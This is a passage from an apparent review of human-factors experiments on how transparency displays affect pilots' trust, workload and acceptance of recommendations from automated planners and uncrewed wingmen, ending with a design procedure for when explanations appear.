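| Workload after each block (NASA-TLX, 0–100) | 61.1 | 62.2 | 61.8 | 59.9 |
| Workload during the task (1–10) | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| Multitasking score | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| System-monitoring score | 63.8 | 67.6 | 66.6 | 67.3 |
| Comprehension (SAGAT, 0–1) | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
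| Projection (SAGAT, 0–1) | 0.21 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.54 |

Of the ten workload measures, only the multitasking and system-monitoring scores changed reliably with the panel, and both were higher. The measures that did not change reliably included both workload ratings, pupil size and heart rhythm. *The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery* (Vogl, McCurry and colleagues, 2024), which describes the software, gives a formula in which a higher monitoring score means a faster response. The aviators therefore seem to have done slightly better with the panel.

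A sign error could explain the contradiction. Before the analysis, the researchers reversed the performance scores so that a higher number would always mean more workload, and they may then have read the reversed scores as if higher still meant better. The multitasking result is odd under either reading, because the display accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in that score, while the monitoring score changed by only about two points and the other three task scores did not change reliably.

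Projection scores were also higher with the panel, but the researchers conclude that projection was worse. Their description of the scoring leaves it unclear which is right. One projection question asked how many seconds remained until the next workload prompt, and the researchers say they scored numerical answers by percentage deviation from the truth. If they left the scores in that form, a higher score would mean a worse answer, but they also write that higher scores always mean better awareness.

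Only the loss in comprehension appears in both the averages and the conclusion. Most of it occurred with forced handovers, where the score fell from 0.70 to 0.57, compared with a fall from 0.85 to 0.82 with voluntary handovers.

#### Who controls the handover

Voluntary handovers improved comprehension with either display, partly because one question asked which tasks had been automated during the previous round. Aviators who had handed over a task themselves would remember, but those whose task the software took over might not have noticed. Similarly, a pilot supervising Wingman Two who was looking elsewhere during the eight seconds might not know that the patrol area is uncovered, so the display should keep showing the change after the deadline passes.

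Trust also followed the handover method (η² = 0.34), while the panel had no significant effect on it. Trust questionnaires did not change reliably, however. The clearest difference was in how much of their looking time aviators gave to the fuel task while the software was running it:

| | No panel | Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Forced handover | 18% | 33% |
| Voluntary handover | 12% | 14% |

The extra looking, which the researchers counted as distrust, may have been sensible. A pilot who may get the fuel task back at any moment needs to monitor it, however good the software is.

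The same ambiguity affects attempts to measure trust from gaze in air combat. Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, note that the Air Combat Evolution programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) assessed pilots' trust from eye tracking and from their use of the interface. They also describe a preliminary model that classifies trust from gaze patterns. Such measures may show when a pilot starts watching an agent more closely, but they can't show whether the pilot needs to or which layer of the display would help.

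#### Other explanations for the panel's effect

Even if the panel did burden the aviators, the cause may have been having an extra window to look at rather than transparency itself. With the panel open, aviators looked back at the tracking task less often, an average of 3.1 times instead of 4.1 with forced handovers and 2.8 instead of 3.2 with voluntary ones. Their tracking scores did not suffer. An experimenter could test this possibility by adding a panel of the same size with irrelevant content, such as a moving graph of cabin temperature. If that panel had the same effect, the cause would be the extra scanning rather than the information that the transparency panel provided.

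Wordiness is a less likely cause, because the panel's main feature was a graph. But the graph's line changed continuously, which may have attracted more glances than a fixed sentence would, and the aviators had four other tasks to watch.

The simulation's low fidelity is a reason for caution in applying the results, but it can't easily explain a difference between two displays in the same simulation. Vogl, McCurry and colleagues value the task battery partly because non-pilots can easily learn it. Aviators using it have little chance to apply their knowledge of flying, and they have no outside view or radar picture to draw their attention away from the panel.

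The main limitation for designers of wingman displays is that the software took over the aviators' own tasks and never proposed a plan for an uncrewed aircraft. The experiment therefore could not measure whether aviators correctly accepted or rejected such plans. A graph of a pilot's workload does not help them judge whether a wingman has chosen a sensible route. Vogl and colleagues recommend showing explanations in busy phases only if the pilot asks for them, but their experiment is weak support for applying that advice to explanations of a wingman's plan.

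#### Reliability that pilots did not notice

*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) describes a companion experiment, which suggests that problems can arise when pilots know too little about an agent's performance. In the experiment, 17 Army aviators worked on the same four tasks and could hand over any of them to the automation, either on their own initiative or when the software prompted them. The researchers set the automation's reliability at 70 per cent in some trials and 90 per cent in others.

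The aviators used the automation about as much at either level, and their trust ratings did not predict how much they used it. They were more likely to follow a prompt when their workload was high, much as hurried people in other experiments tended to accept an aid's advice. Using the automation more improved their scores but did not lower their workload ratings.

Each trial lasted about five minutes, which may be too short for pilots to notice the difference between 70 and 90 per cent reliability. Pilots could have similar trouble noticing a change in an autonomous wingman's reliability just after a software update. Displaying the agent's recent successes and failures might help them notice sooner, but Ranes and colleagues did not test this.

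### Airline pilots and a landing planner

The best evidence from pilots about the layers themselves comes from NASA's emergency planner, which compares the runways an aircraft could reach, estimates the risk of each and recommends one. *An Experimental Study of the Effect of Transparency on Pilot Trust* (Ho, Koltai and Johnson, 2014) describes an earlier simulator test in which many pilots preferred long runways even when a shorter one had better weather and winds. Pilots who chose a worse diversion to get a longer runway tended to crash. The researchers thought that pilots might have chosen differently if the planner's display had made the risks clearer.

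Researchers compared three displays in a simple simulation with 12 commercial pilots and found that the amount of explanation affected trust. A team from NASA and the Air Force then ran a more realistic version, which Sadler, Battiste and colleagues report in *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*.

| Display | What it added | Closest SAT layer |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The recommended airport and runway, with the runway's length, the type of approach and the distance | Action |
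| Value | The chance of landing at the first attempt, such as 55 per cent | Projection |
| Logic | The factors behind that figure on the way, during the approach and at landing | Reasoning |

Twelve airline pilots, all but one with more than 10,000 flight hours, acted as dispatchers at a ground station. In each of six scenarios, they had to find new destinations for six aircraft under time pressure. Each pilot used each display in two scenarios, and so handled 12 diversions per display.

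With more transparent displays, the pilots trusted the planner more and accepted more of its recommendations. They were also less likely to check the weather reports and approach charts behind a recommendation, or to look at other airports. *Shaping Trust Through Transparent Design*, by Lyons, Sadler and colleagues, describes an experiment with the same three displays and 13 commercial pilots. This is probably the same experiment, reported with a slightly different number of pilots, so the two publications should not count as separate evidence.

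#### A planner that was always right

The pilots were right to accept more of the planner's recommendations, because it always chose the option it calculated to have the lowest risk. But a pilot who approved all 36 diversions without looking at any data would have had a perfect record, so the experiment can't show whether the fuller displays would help pilots catch a mistake.

The drop in checking is therefore ambiguous, as it was when students stopped using their calculators. Pilots were less likely to open the current weather report when they had the planner's figure and reasons, although the report would reveal any new storm the planner had missed. The researchers would have needed to include wrong recommendations to find out whether this mattered.

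#### A forecast without reasons

The value display was close to a test of action and projection without reasoning, the combination that Chen and colleagues suggested for people short of time. Trust and acceptance rose across the three displays. The test was only partial because pilots could call up the underlying data with any display, and no display gave reasons without the forecast. The only projection was the chance of landing, which is useful, but a pilot may also need to know how much fuel will be left or how far passengers will be from a hospital.

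The best option had an 80 to 100 per cent chance of landing at the first attempt for half the aircraft, and a 40 to 65 per cent chance for the rest. Pilots checked more and explored more alternatives when the risk was high. The extra checking is understandable when an aircraft is in trouble, but it could not improve the planner's choice, which was just as sound in those cases.

The gap between the planner's first and second choices might be a better guide. Suppose the recommended airport has a 55 per cent chance of landing. If the next best has a 53 per cent chance, the pilot loses little by choosing it for some other reason, such as a better hospital nearby. If it has only a 30 per cent chance, overriding the planner lowers the chance of landing by 25 percentage points, and the pilot should have a strong reason to do so. Wingman Two could show the same comparison by displaying Wingman One's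 chance of finding the radar beside its own.

The landing planner waited for a pilot to act on its advice, but other agents intervene on their own. *Experimental Validation Of Pilot Situation Awareness Enhancement Through Transparency Design* applies the SAT model to a prototype planning associate for missions with several vehicles, in which either the pilot or the agent can take the initiative. Its premise is that pilots who do not understand an agent's proposed actions may lose situation awareness and trust. An agent that intervenes when it estimates that the pilot is overloaded needs to explain both why it proposes a new plan and why it is interrupting now. A pilot might agree with the plan but still want to correct the agent's assessment that help was needed.

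### Four wingmen in an F-16 simulator

The experiment by Scielzo and Lin of the training company CAE comes much closer to the job of supervising Collaborative Combat Aircraft. Fourteen military pilots and 14 people with almost no flying experience sat in an F-16 training simulator and directed four uncrewed wingmen from a tablet. Their mission was to find and destroy enemy air defences.

In each mission, the wingmen detected five possible targets, some of them decoys. The tablet combined the wingmen's sensor data into a confidence score for each target. Participants were to treat a score above 80 per cent as a recommendation to attack. They could also open the data from individual wingmen to check the combined score. In two of the four missions, they had to steer around hostile boats.

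The scores were sometimes wrong, so a decoy could look like a real target. After each decision, participants saw a message indicating whether they had been right. They could rate their trust from 1 to 5 on the tablet at any time, and the scale blinked if they had not done so for 45 seconds.

Average trust was 3.82 in the two missions that began with accurate scores and 2.37 in the two that began with inaccurate ones. Participants also followed more of the recommendations and identified more targets correctly when the early scores were accurate. Scielzo and Lin concluded that accuracy at the start of a mission set people's trust, and that later changes in accuracy did not significantly alter it.

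| Mission | Accuracy of the five scores | Accurate scores |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | All accurate | 5 |
| 3 | Three accurate, then two inaccurate | 3 |
| 1 | Three inaccurate, then two accurate | 2 |
| 4 | All inaccurate | 0 |

This order follows the paper's description of the results. The paper's summary of the design gives different patterns for missions 3 and 4, which would make the trust ratings very hard to explain.

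The gap between 3.82 and 2.37 exaggerates the effect of early accuracy, because the missions that began well also had more accurate scores overall (8 out of 10, against 2 out of 10). Comparisons between individual missions are more informative. Trust differed significantly between missions 1 and 3, which had nearly the same number of accurate scores in opposite orders, but not between missions 2 and 3 or missions 1 and 4, where the totals differed by two. This is consistent with the idea that first impressions matter. However, mission 1 had hostile boats and mission 3 did not, so the extra work may explain part of the difference in trust between them.

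A mission average also can't show how trust changed during the mission. If trust started at 4 and fell to 2 after the fourth score, the average for mission 3 could still be fairly high. Ratings from before and after the change in accuracy would show the effect on trust better.

The experiment varied how accurate the scores were and how much other work people had. Everyone had the same display, so it can't show whether the confidence scores or the sensor data behind them improved anyone's decisions. It does raise the problem that a wrongly high confidence score will discourage pilots from checking when they most need to. The student experiment on confidence values avoided this problem by keeping its values accurate.

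The participants learned of each error during the mission, but a real pilot might not find out for hours whether a destroyed target was a decoy. A pilot whose first flights with an autonomous wingman go well could also keep trusting it after conditions change. The display could reduce this risk by showing when the agent is working outside the conditions covered by its track record, with a label such as "First use against this radar type".

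### Ten seconds to judge a target

In a French experiment reported in *Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters* (Hurault, Jarry and colleagues, 2026), 40 military aircrew with an average age of 24 flew a 15-minute low-level route in virtual reality. Every 90 seconds, a simulated drone proposed a target. The cockpit display showed the target and a reference object, with a short statement of where one lay relative to the other. The aircrew had up to ten seconds to judge whether the statement was correct, and half the statements were wrong.

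After the first flight, 18 of the 40 spent 45 minutes at a computer practising 160 such judgements, with feedback after each. Everyone flew again the next day.

| | Errors, first flight | Errors, second flight | Time to answer, first flight | Time to answer, second flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With practice session | 48% | 25% | 7.5 seconds | 6.0 seconds |
| Without practice session | 51% | 43% | 7.9 seconds | 7.1 seconds |

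On the first flight, the aircrew did no better than chance. Some of the errors may have been late answers, depending on how the researchers counted those. Either way, people with normal vision and flight-simulator experience could not reliably compare one short statement with one picture in ten seconds while flying low. Their average response times were close to Wingman Two's eight-second limit, which would have cut off many of their answers.

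The practice session cut errors by nearly half, but workload ratings fell about equally in both groups. Hurault and colleagues tested people one day later on the same kind of judgement they had practised, so the results don't show how long the improvement lasts or whether it carries over to other decisions.

Because the display stayed the same, this experiment provides no direct evidence about the layers. The feedback during practice included a compass aligned with the picture, which helped people see how the target and the reference object were related. Adding the same compass to the flight display might give aircrew some of the benefit of 45 minutes of practice from their first flight. Designers could measure how far a better display can replace training by comparing displays with and without the compass, for aircrew with and without practice.

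### Why pilots and students may differ

An airline captain who reads that a planner recommends a short runway because of the crosswind can judge whether the crosswind matters for that type of aircraft, while a student would have to trust the planner's recommendation. An agent's reasons should therefore help pilots reject bad plans more than they help students, provided the reasons concern things the pilots know about. The landing-planner experiments included too few wrong recommendations to test this.

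Experience can also mislead pilots, who kept preferring long runways even when wind and weather made a shorter one safer, perhaps because that preference is usually sensible. When an agent's advice depends on many factors, an expert may reject a good recommendation because it breaks a familiar rule. A student who does not know the rule would not make that mistake. Reasons that address the rule directly, such as "Shorter runway, but no crosswind", may be worth the time pilots spend reading them, even if they add nothing for students.

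Skill at flying doesn't seem to transfer automatically to new supervisory tasks. The French aircrew performed at chance on their first flight. Among the aviators Ranes and colleagues tested, neither age nor flight hours predicted performance on the four tasks. Experienced pilots may perform much like other capable adults on simple desktop tests, so recruiting pilots doesn't by itself make a result apply to the cockpit.

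Pilots may also start out more willing to trust technology. In the F-16 simulator study, they scored 3.96 out of 5 on a questionnaire about their general readiness to trust it, compared with 3.58 for the non-pilots. Greater readiness to trust could make pilots accept more advice, both good and bad. But the pilots were about 50 years old on average and the non-pilots about 33, so the difference may have more to do with age or career than with flying.

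Another possible reason that fuller displays seem to help students more than pilots is that the students had time to learn to read them. In the Australian experiments, students made a hundred or more decisions, and in one experiment the fuller display helped only in later blocks. The airline pilots made 12 decisions with each display, and the Army aviators had ten minutes with each combination after a short practice run.

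To separate these causes, a study would need to give pilots and students the same task, the same practice and many wrong recommendations. Scielzo and Lin had both groups fly the same missions, but they did not report whether pilots were better at identifying targets or at rejecting inaccurate scores. Their 14 pilots could have seen at most 140 inaccurate scores in total, far too few to detect a small change in correct rejections.

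## Choosing when each layer appears

After deciding what each layer contains, a designer must choose when the pilot sees it. There are four main policies, and one display can use different policies for different items.

| Policy | What it costs the pilot | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Always on the screen | Reading time for every proposal, even obvious ones | The pilot stops reading it |
| On request | A moment to decide whether to ask, and a button press | The pilot doesn't suspect a bad proposal and never asks |
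| When the software judges it useful | A screen that changes, and learning what makes it change | The software misjudges, and the pilot takes a bare screen to mean that all is well |
| In the briefing or debrief | Time on the ground, and remembering it in the air | The facts change after take-off, or the explanation comes after the harm |

Short facts that a pilot would not think to ask for, such as "Goes unless vetoed", are well suited to staying on the screen. Longer items take time to read, which a hurried pilot may not have.

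A briefing suits rules that hold for the whole flight. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019), a study of automated driving, found that trust dropped for a while after malfunctions, then recovered as the car drove without error. Telling people about the system beforehand prevented the drop. Preventing it is useful when the malfunction is known and harmless. But a pilot's trust ought to drop at the first sign of a new fault, so a briefing should describe which failures to expect, not just reassure pilots that some will happen.

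A debrief comes too late to help with the decision it explains, but it can replay that decision in full, with its outcome. A pilot might learn after landing that Wingman Two chased a decoy, and treat the next similar proposal differently.

### What people do when they can ask

In their two 2025 experiments, Tatasciore and colleagues let students choose between the low and high displays for 50 missions. In one experiment, students rated each mission's difficulty after its six-second preview and then chose a display. In the other, they began with the low display and could click for the high one at any time. Both experiments also contributed to the pooled analysis of fixed displays.

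| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 73 | 88 |
| Missions on which they chose the high display | 39% | 43% |
| Students who never chose it | 12 | 21 |
| Students who always chose it | 4 | 12 |

Tatasciore and colleagues deliberately designed the high-transparency display to appear at once and add little clutter, because people in a trial run were already more reluctant to choose it than expected.

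In the first experiment, students tended to choose the high display for harder missions. The missions for which they wanted it had an average difficulty rating of 5.5 out of 10, against 3.9 for the others. Higher risk made no reliable difference, as they chose it on 40 per cent of high-risk missions and 37 per cent of low-risk ones.

Having the choice did not improve sensitivity or correct rejections compared with either fixed display. Students accepted slightly more correct advice than with the fixed low display (91 per cent against 88 in the first experiment), but they were also more inclined to accept advice in general. In the first experiment, they rated workload higher after the missions with a choice than after those without, even though the block without a choice was twice as long. The second experiment found no reliable increase.

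Tatasciore and colleagues expected people to study information more carefully if they had asked for it. They couldn't check this directly, because students asked for more information on harder missions, where they would make more mistakes anyway. The researchers suggest that people may be poor judges of when they need help, and that a difficulty score on the screen might guide them.

A difficulty score would solve only part of the problem, because the agent can be wrong about a mission that looks easy to the operator. If arrival time carries 80 per cent of the weight and one vehicle is plainly faster, few operators would ask for more information, even though the agent may have missed a storm on that vehicle's route.

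#### The earlier study with more requests

People asked for high transparency more often in an experiment reported in *Demand-Driven Transparency for Monitoring Intelligent Agents* (Vered, Howe and colleagues, 2020). Tatasciore and colleagues report that participants chose it on 68 per cent of trials and decided faster than people who had to step through all the information in a fixed order.

An early report of this work appears in the workshop proceedings *Interaction Design for Explainable AI* (Madumal, Singh and colleagues, 2018). In the study, 36 students used uncrewed vehicles to watch over sites on and off the coast. An agent offered two plans, and the student picked one or rejected both. Separate tabs showed the facts the agent had perceived, what it inferred from them, and what it predicted. Students who could open the tabs freely took about 15 per cent less time and trusted the agent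 more than those who saw them in a fixed order. They also chose correctly 55 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for the fixed order, but that difference could easily be chance.

The studies' different comparison displays explain much of the contrast with the 2025 results. People who can skip tabs tend to finish sooner than people who must open them all. The Australian students' alternative was a display that showed everything at once, and choosing saved no time compared with that. Vered and colleagues' study is therefore good evidence against forcing a pilot through a sequence of screens, but it doesn't show that providing information on request works better than a well-designed full display.

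The students in Vered and colleagues' experiment may also have needed the information more. Unless they opened a tab, they saw the agent's plans without any explanation, and the task was designed to be complex enough that they would have to rely on the agent. In the Australian study, the low display and the map together already contained enough information to work out the right answer.

### Should a cockpit hide explanations by default?

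Vogl and colleagues advise Army designers to hide the automation's explanations by default and to show more on request, in selected phases of flight, or in training. For example, they would keep the display plain during very low flying or in poor visibility. They tested Army aviators with the explanatory panel either open or closed, so they did not test the on-request display they recommend.

The advice is attractive for a pilot with no time to spare, but its drawbacks depend on which proposals the pilot asks about. Suppose an agent makes 100 proposals, 20 of them wrong, and the pilot asks for an explanation of 40. The pilot rejects half of the wrong proposals when there is no explanation and 80 per cent when there is one. An explanation takes three seconds to read, and asking for it takes one more. The figure of 40 is close to what the students did, and the others are invented.

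| Policy | Wrong proposals explained | Wrong proposals rejected | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 0 of 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Always on the screen | 20 of 20 | 16 | 300 seconds |
| On request, and the pilot can't guess which are wrong | 8 of 20 | 12.4 | 160 seconds |
| On request, and the pilot suspects most of the wrong ones | 16 of 20 | 14.8 | 160 seconds |

Showing explanations only on request saves 140 seconds in either case, but the pilot accepts between 1.2 and 3.6 more wrong proposals than with explanations always on the screen. That trade-off is reasonable for search routes but terrible for targets. The table also makes the permanent display look better than it is, because it assumes that the pilot reads every explanation, which a busy pilot won't.

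A fully plain display also gives the pilot no grounds for suspicion, and so no reason to ask for an explanation. A short reason such as "Missile radar, not on map" can provide those grounds. Vogl and colleagues' advice is therefore sound for the long explanation, but not for the few words most likely to expose a serious mistake. Those words should stay on the screen, and the details of route, weather and fuel can appear when the pilot presses a button.

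### A controller that chooses the display

If people don't ask for information when they should, software might decide when to show it. The most complete attempt is *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020), which describes a controller that changes how much information it shows from one decision to the next.

Their participants searched simulated buildings that might contain gunmen. A robot checked each building first and recommended light or heavy armour. A search took three seconds in light armour and seven in heavy, but participants who met gunmen while wearing light armour received a 20-second penalty. The robot was right 70 per cent of the time. The low-transparency display showed the robot's finding and recommendation, the medium one added a bar showing how much danger the robot had sensed, and the high one added seven thermal images from inside the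 building.

The controller uses a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model for choosing actions when the true state of things is hidden. Here the hidden states are the person's trust and workload, each either low or high. The controller repeats these steps:

1. It records whether the person agreed with the last recommendation and how long the answer took.
2. It updates its estimate of the hidden states. Agreement points to high trust, and an answer in less than about 1.2 seconds points to low workload.
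3. It notes what the robot is recommending now and whether the previous recommendation was right. For each of the three displays, it then predicts how trust and workload will change.
4. It converts those predictions into a reward, which is higher when the person loses less time through bad decisions and slow answers.
5. It picks the display with the best expected reward, counting later decisions as well as this one.

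The update in step 2 follows Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) ∝ p(o | s′) × Σ p(s′ | s, a) b(s)

Here b(s) is the old probability of state s, and the sum runs over all the old states. The term p(s′ | s, a) is the chance of moving to state s′ after action a, which covers the recommendation, the previous result and the display. The term p(o | s′) is the chance of observing that answer from someone in state s′. The reward in step 4 is

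R = ζ × R(decision) + (1 − ζ) × R(time)

where a larger ζ puts more weight on good decisions and less on quick ones.

Akash and colleagues estimated the probabilities from 196 people who each made 45 decisions with fixed displays. They then tested controllers with three values of ζ in two online experiments of 100 and 97 people.

People made the best decisions with the fixed high display but answered slowly, while with the fixed low display they answered quickly but made the worst decisions. The controllers fell between these two displays on both decision quality and response time. The controller with ζ at 0.5 never used the high display, while the one with ζ at 0.91 used it when the estimated probability of high trust was very high. With ζ at 0.91, people made better decisions than with the fixed medium display but answered more slowly.

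A designer can thus adjust the trade-off between accuracy and speed. Estimating trust and workload may not have contributed anything, because a display that switched at random between low and high transparency would probably also give intermediate results. A fair test would show another group the same mixture of displays in random order.

#### What the controller leaves out

The controller's measure of "trust" is almost the same as agreement. If high and low trust start out equally likely, a single agreement raises the estimated probability of high trust to 99.7 per cent. The estimate can't distinguish a person who agreed after studying the thermal images from one who agreed without looking.

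A related problem is that the reward assumes people at a given level of trust agree equally often with right and wrong recommendations. When the recommendation is light armour, someone who always follows it loses an average of 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds, while someone who always ignores it loses 7. Under this assumption, the controller should make people disagree, and the high-transparency display scores better for lowering their trust. But someone who accepts 90 per cent of the right light-armour advice and only 30 per cent of the wrong loses about 5.9 seconds, less than either. In signal detection terms, the controller manages the operator's bias (how readily they accept recommendations) but cannot represent their sensitivity (how well they tell right recommendations from wrong ones), even though improving sensitivity is the main reason to show an explanation.

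#### Running it in a cockpit

A version for pilots would have to solve several practical problems:

- With a veto display, no answer may mean that the pilot agrees or hasn't noticed. The controller would need an acknowledgement or a gaze record to tell these apart.
- A slow answer may mean that the pilot was in a hard turn, so the model would have to include what the fighter is doing.
- Step 3 requires knowing whether the last recommendation was right, which may be unclear for hours in combat.
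- The original model used about 8,800 decisions. Forty pilots would have to make some 220 each to match it, and a software update could make their data obsolete.
- Akash and colleagues fitted the model to people whose display stayed the same throughout a mission. They acknowledge that rapid switching may itself affect trust and workload, so the pilots' data would have to include switching.

Sensors on the pilot's body are unlikely to fill these gaps soon. Vogl and colleagues say that turning raw physiological signals into usable decisions is not yet technically feasible, and they instead calculated workload from the tasks on the screen. A cockpit controller could do the same. Designers should also calculate the controller's reward for each display from the measured rates at which pilots accept right and wrong advice, and should never let it remove the proposed action or the authority label.

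A simpler design chooses when to show each layer based on facts about the agent, without estimating the pilot's mental state. The display could add an explanation whenever two sensors disagree, or when the agent meets a type of radar it was never tested on. Pilots can learn such a rule in a briefing. The rule will miss errors the agent has no sign of, so the briefing should also explain that the agent may be wrong even when no explanation appears.

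In the 2018 workshop proceedings, Steven Wark and colleagues describe software that combines automatic notices with requests from the operator. It works with Allied IMPACT, a system for one operator supervising more than a dozen vehicles, and records which reports led to which tasks. When a new intelligence report means that an aircraft's task needs another look, the software notifies the operator that an explanation is ready. It adjusts the explanation's length to the operator's workload and likely knowledge. Wark and colleagues demonstrated the idea but reported no test of whether it improves decisions.

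### Telling people to check

Software can also prompt the operator without changing the display. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, Tatasciore and Loft tested trust-calibration feedback that told people to slow down and check carefully, but it did not make their use of advice more accurate. Every participant also used both the low- and high-transparency displays. The high-transparency display improved accuracy, speed and workload, but the feedback did not increase those benefits.

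Prompts have worked better in other studies. In *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*, 70 people looked for potholes with a simulated drone, either checking manually or relying on its automatic inspection. The software inferred from their behavior when their trust was poorly calibrated, then displayed a cue. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* describes a similar framework, with cues for both over-trust and under-trust, that improved trust and team performance.

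The tasks may account for the difference. Someone who realises that a pothole drone is unreliable can take over the inspection. The Australian students still had to find the error, and "check carefully" gave them no idea where to look. For a pilot with eight seconds, advice to take more time is worse than useless. A prompt such as "Fuel figure is 6 minutes old" at least directs attention to something the pilot can judge.

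### A procedure for designers

The steps below apply these findings to one aircraft and one version of its software.

The designer should start by listing the decisions the pilot may have to make. *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (2020) offers useful questions for teams of drones. In which concrete situations would people need a drone to explain itself, and why? What should the explanation contain? When might a person override the drone after reading it? If no version of an explanation would change what the pilot does, the explanation belongs in the debrief. The designer should also note what happens if the pilot does nothing, which mistake is worse, and how the agent is known to fail.

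2. For each decision, the designer works out how many seconds the pilot has left to read and think, as in the eight-second example, and plans for slow responses as well as average ones.

**3. Assign the layers.** An invented allocation for a wingman might look like this.

| Decision | Time | If the pilot does nothing | On the screen | On request | In the briefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodge a missile | None | Wingman acts | What it did, afterwards | Why | When it may act alone |
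| Leave patrol for a radar | 8 seconds | Wingman goes | Action, countdown, short reason, gap in patrol | Route and fuel | How it avoids missile zones |
| Change a search route | 60 seconds | Wingman waits | Action, added time | Comparison of routes | How it ranks routes |
| Attack a target | Until the pilot approves | Wingman holds fire | Identification, its sources, anything unconfirmed | More sensor images | Which targets testers have tried |

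**4. Testing for accepted errors.** Pilots should fly simulated missions while doing their other normal work, with wrong proposals mixed in. Some of the wrong proposals must look routine, because pilots are least likely to ask about those. Before the test, the team should set the highest rate of accepted errors it will tolerate for each decision. Even if pilots accept none of 60 wrong proposals, the true rate could still be about 5 per cent, assuming the decisions are independent.

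**5. Revise.** The team finds out why the pilot accepted each wrong proposal, because the remedy depends on the cause. If the pilot never saw the proposal, the alert needs fixing. If the pilot saw it but didn't ask for the item that would have exposed the error, that item should appear on the screen without a request. A pilot who asked but ran out of time needs a shorter message or a longer deadline. If the pilot believed a false reason, the display needs an independent source of information, because more explanation from the same agent won't help. The team then repeats the test with new wrong proposals, and again after every software update that changes how the agent decides.
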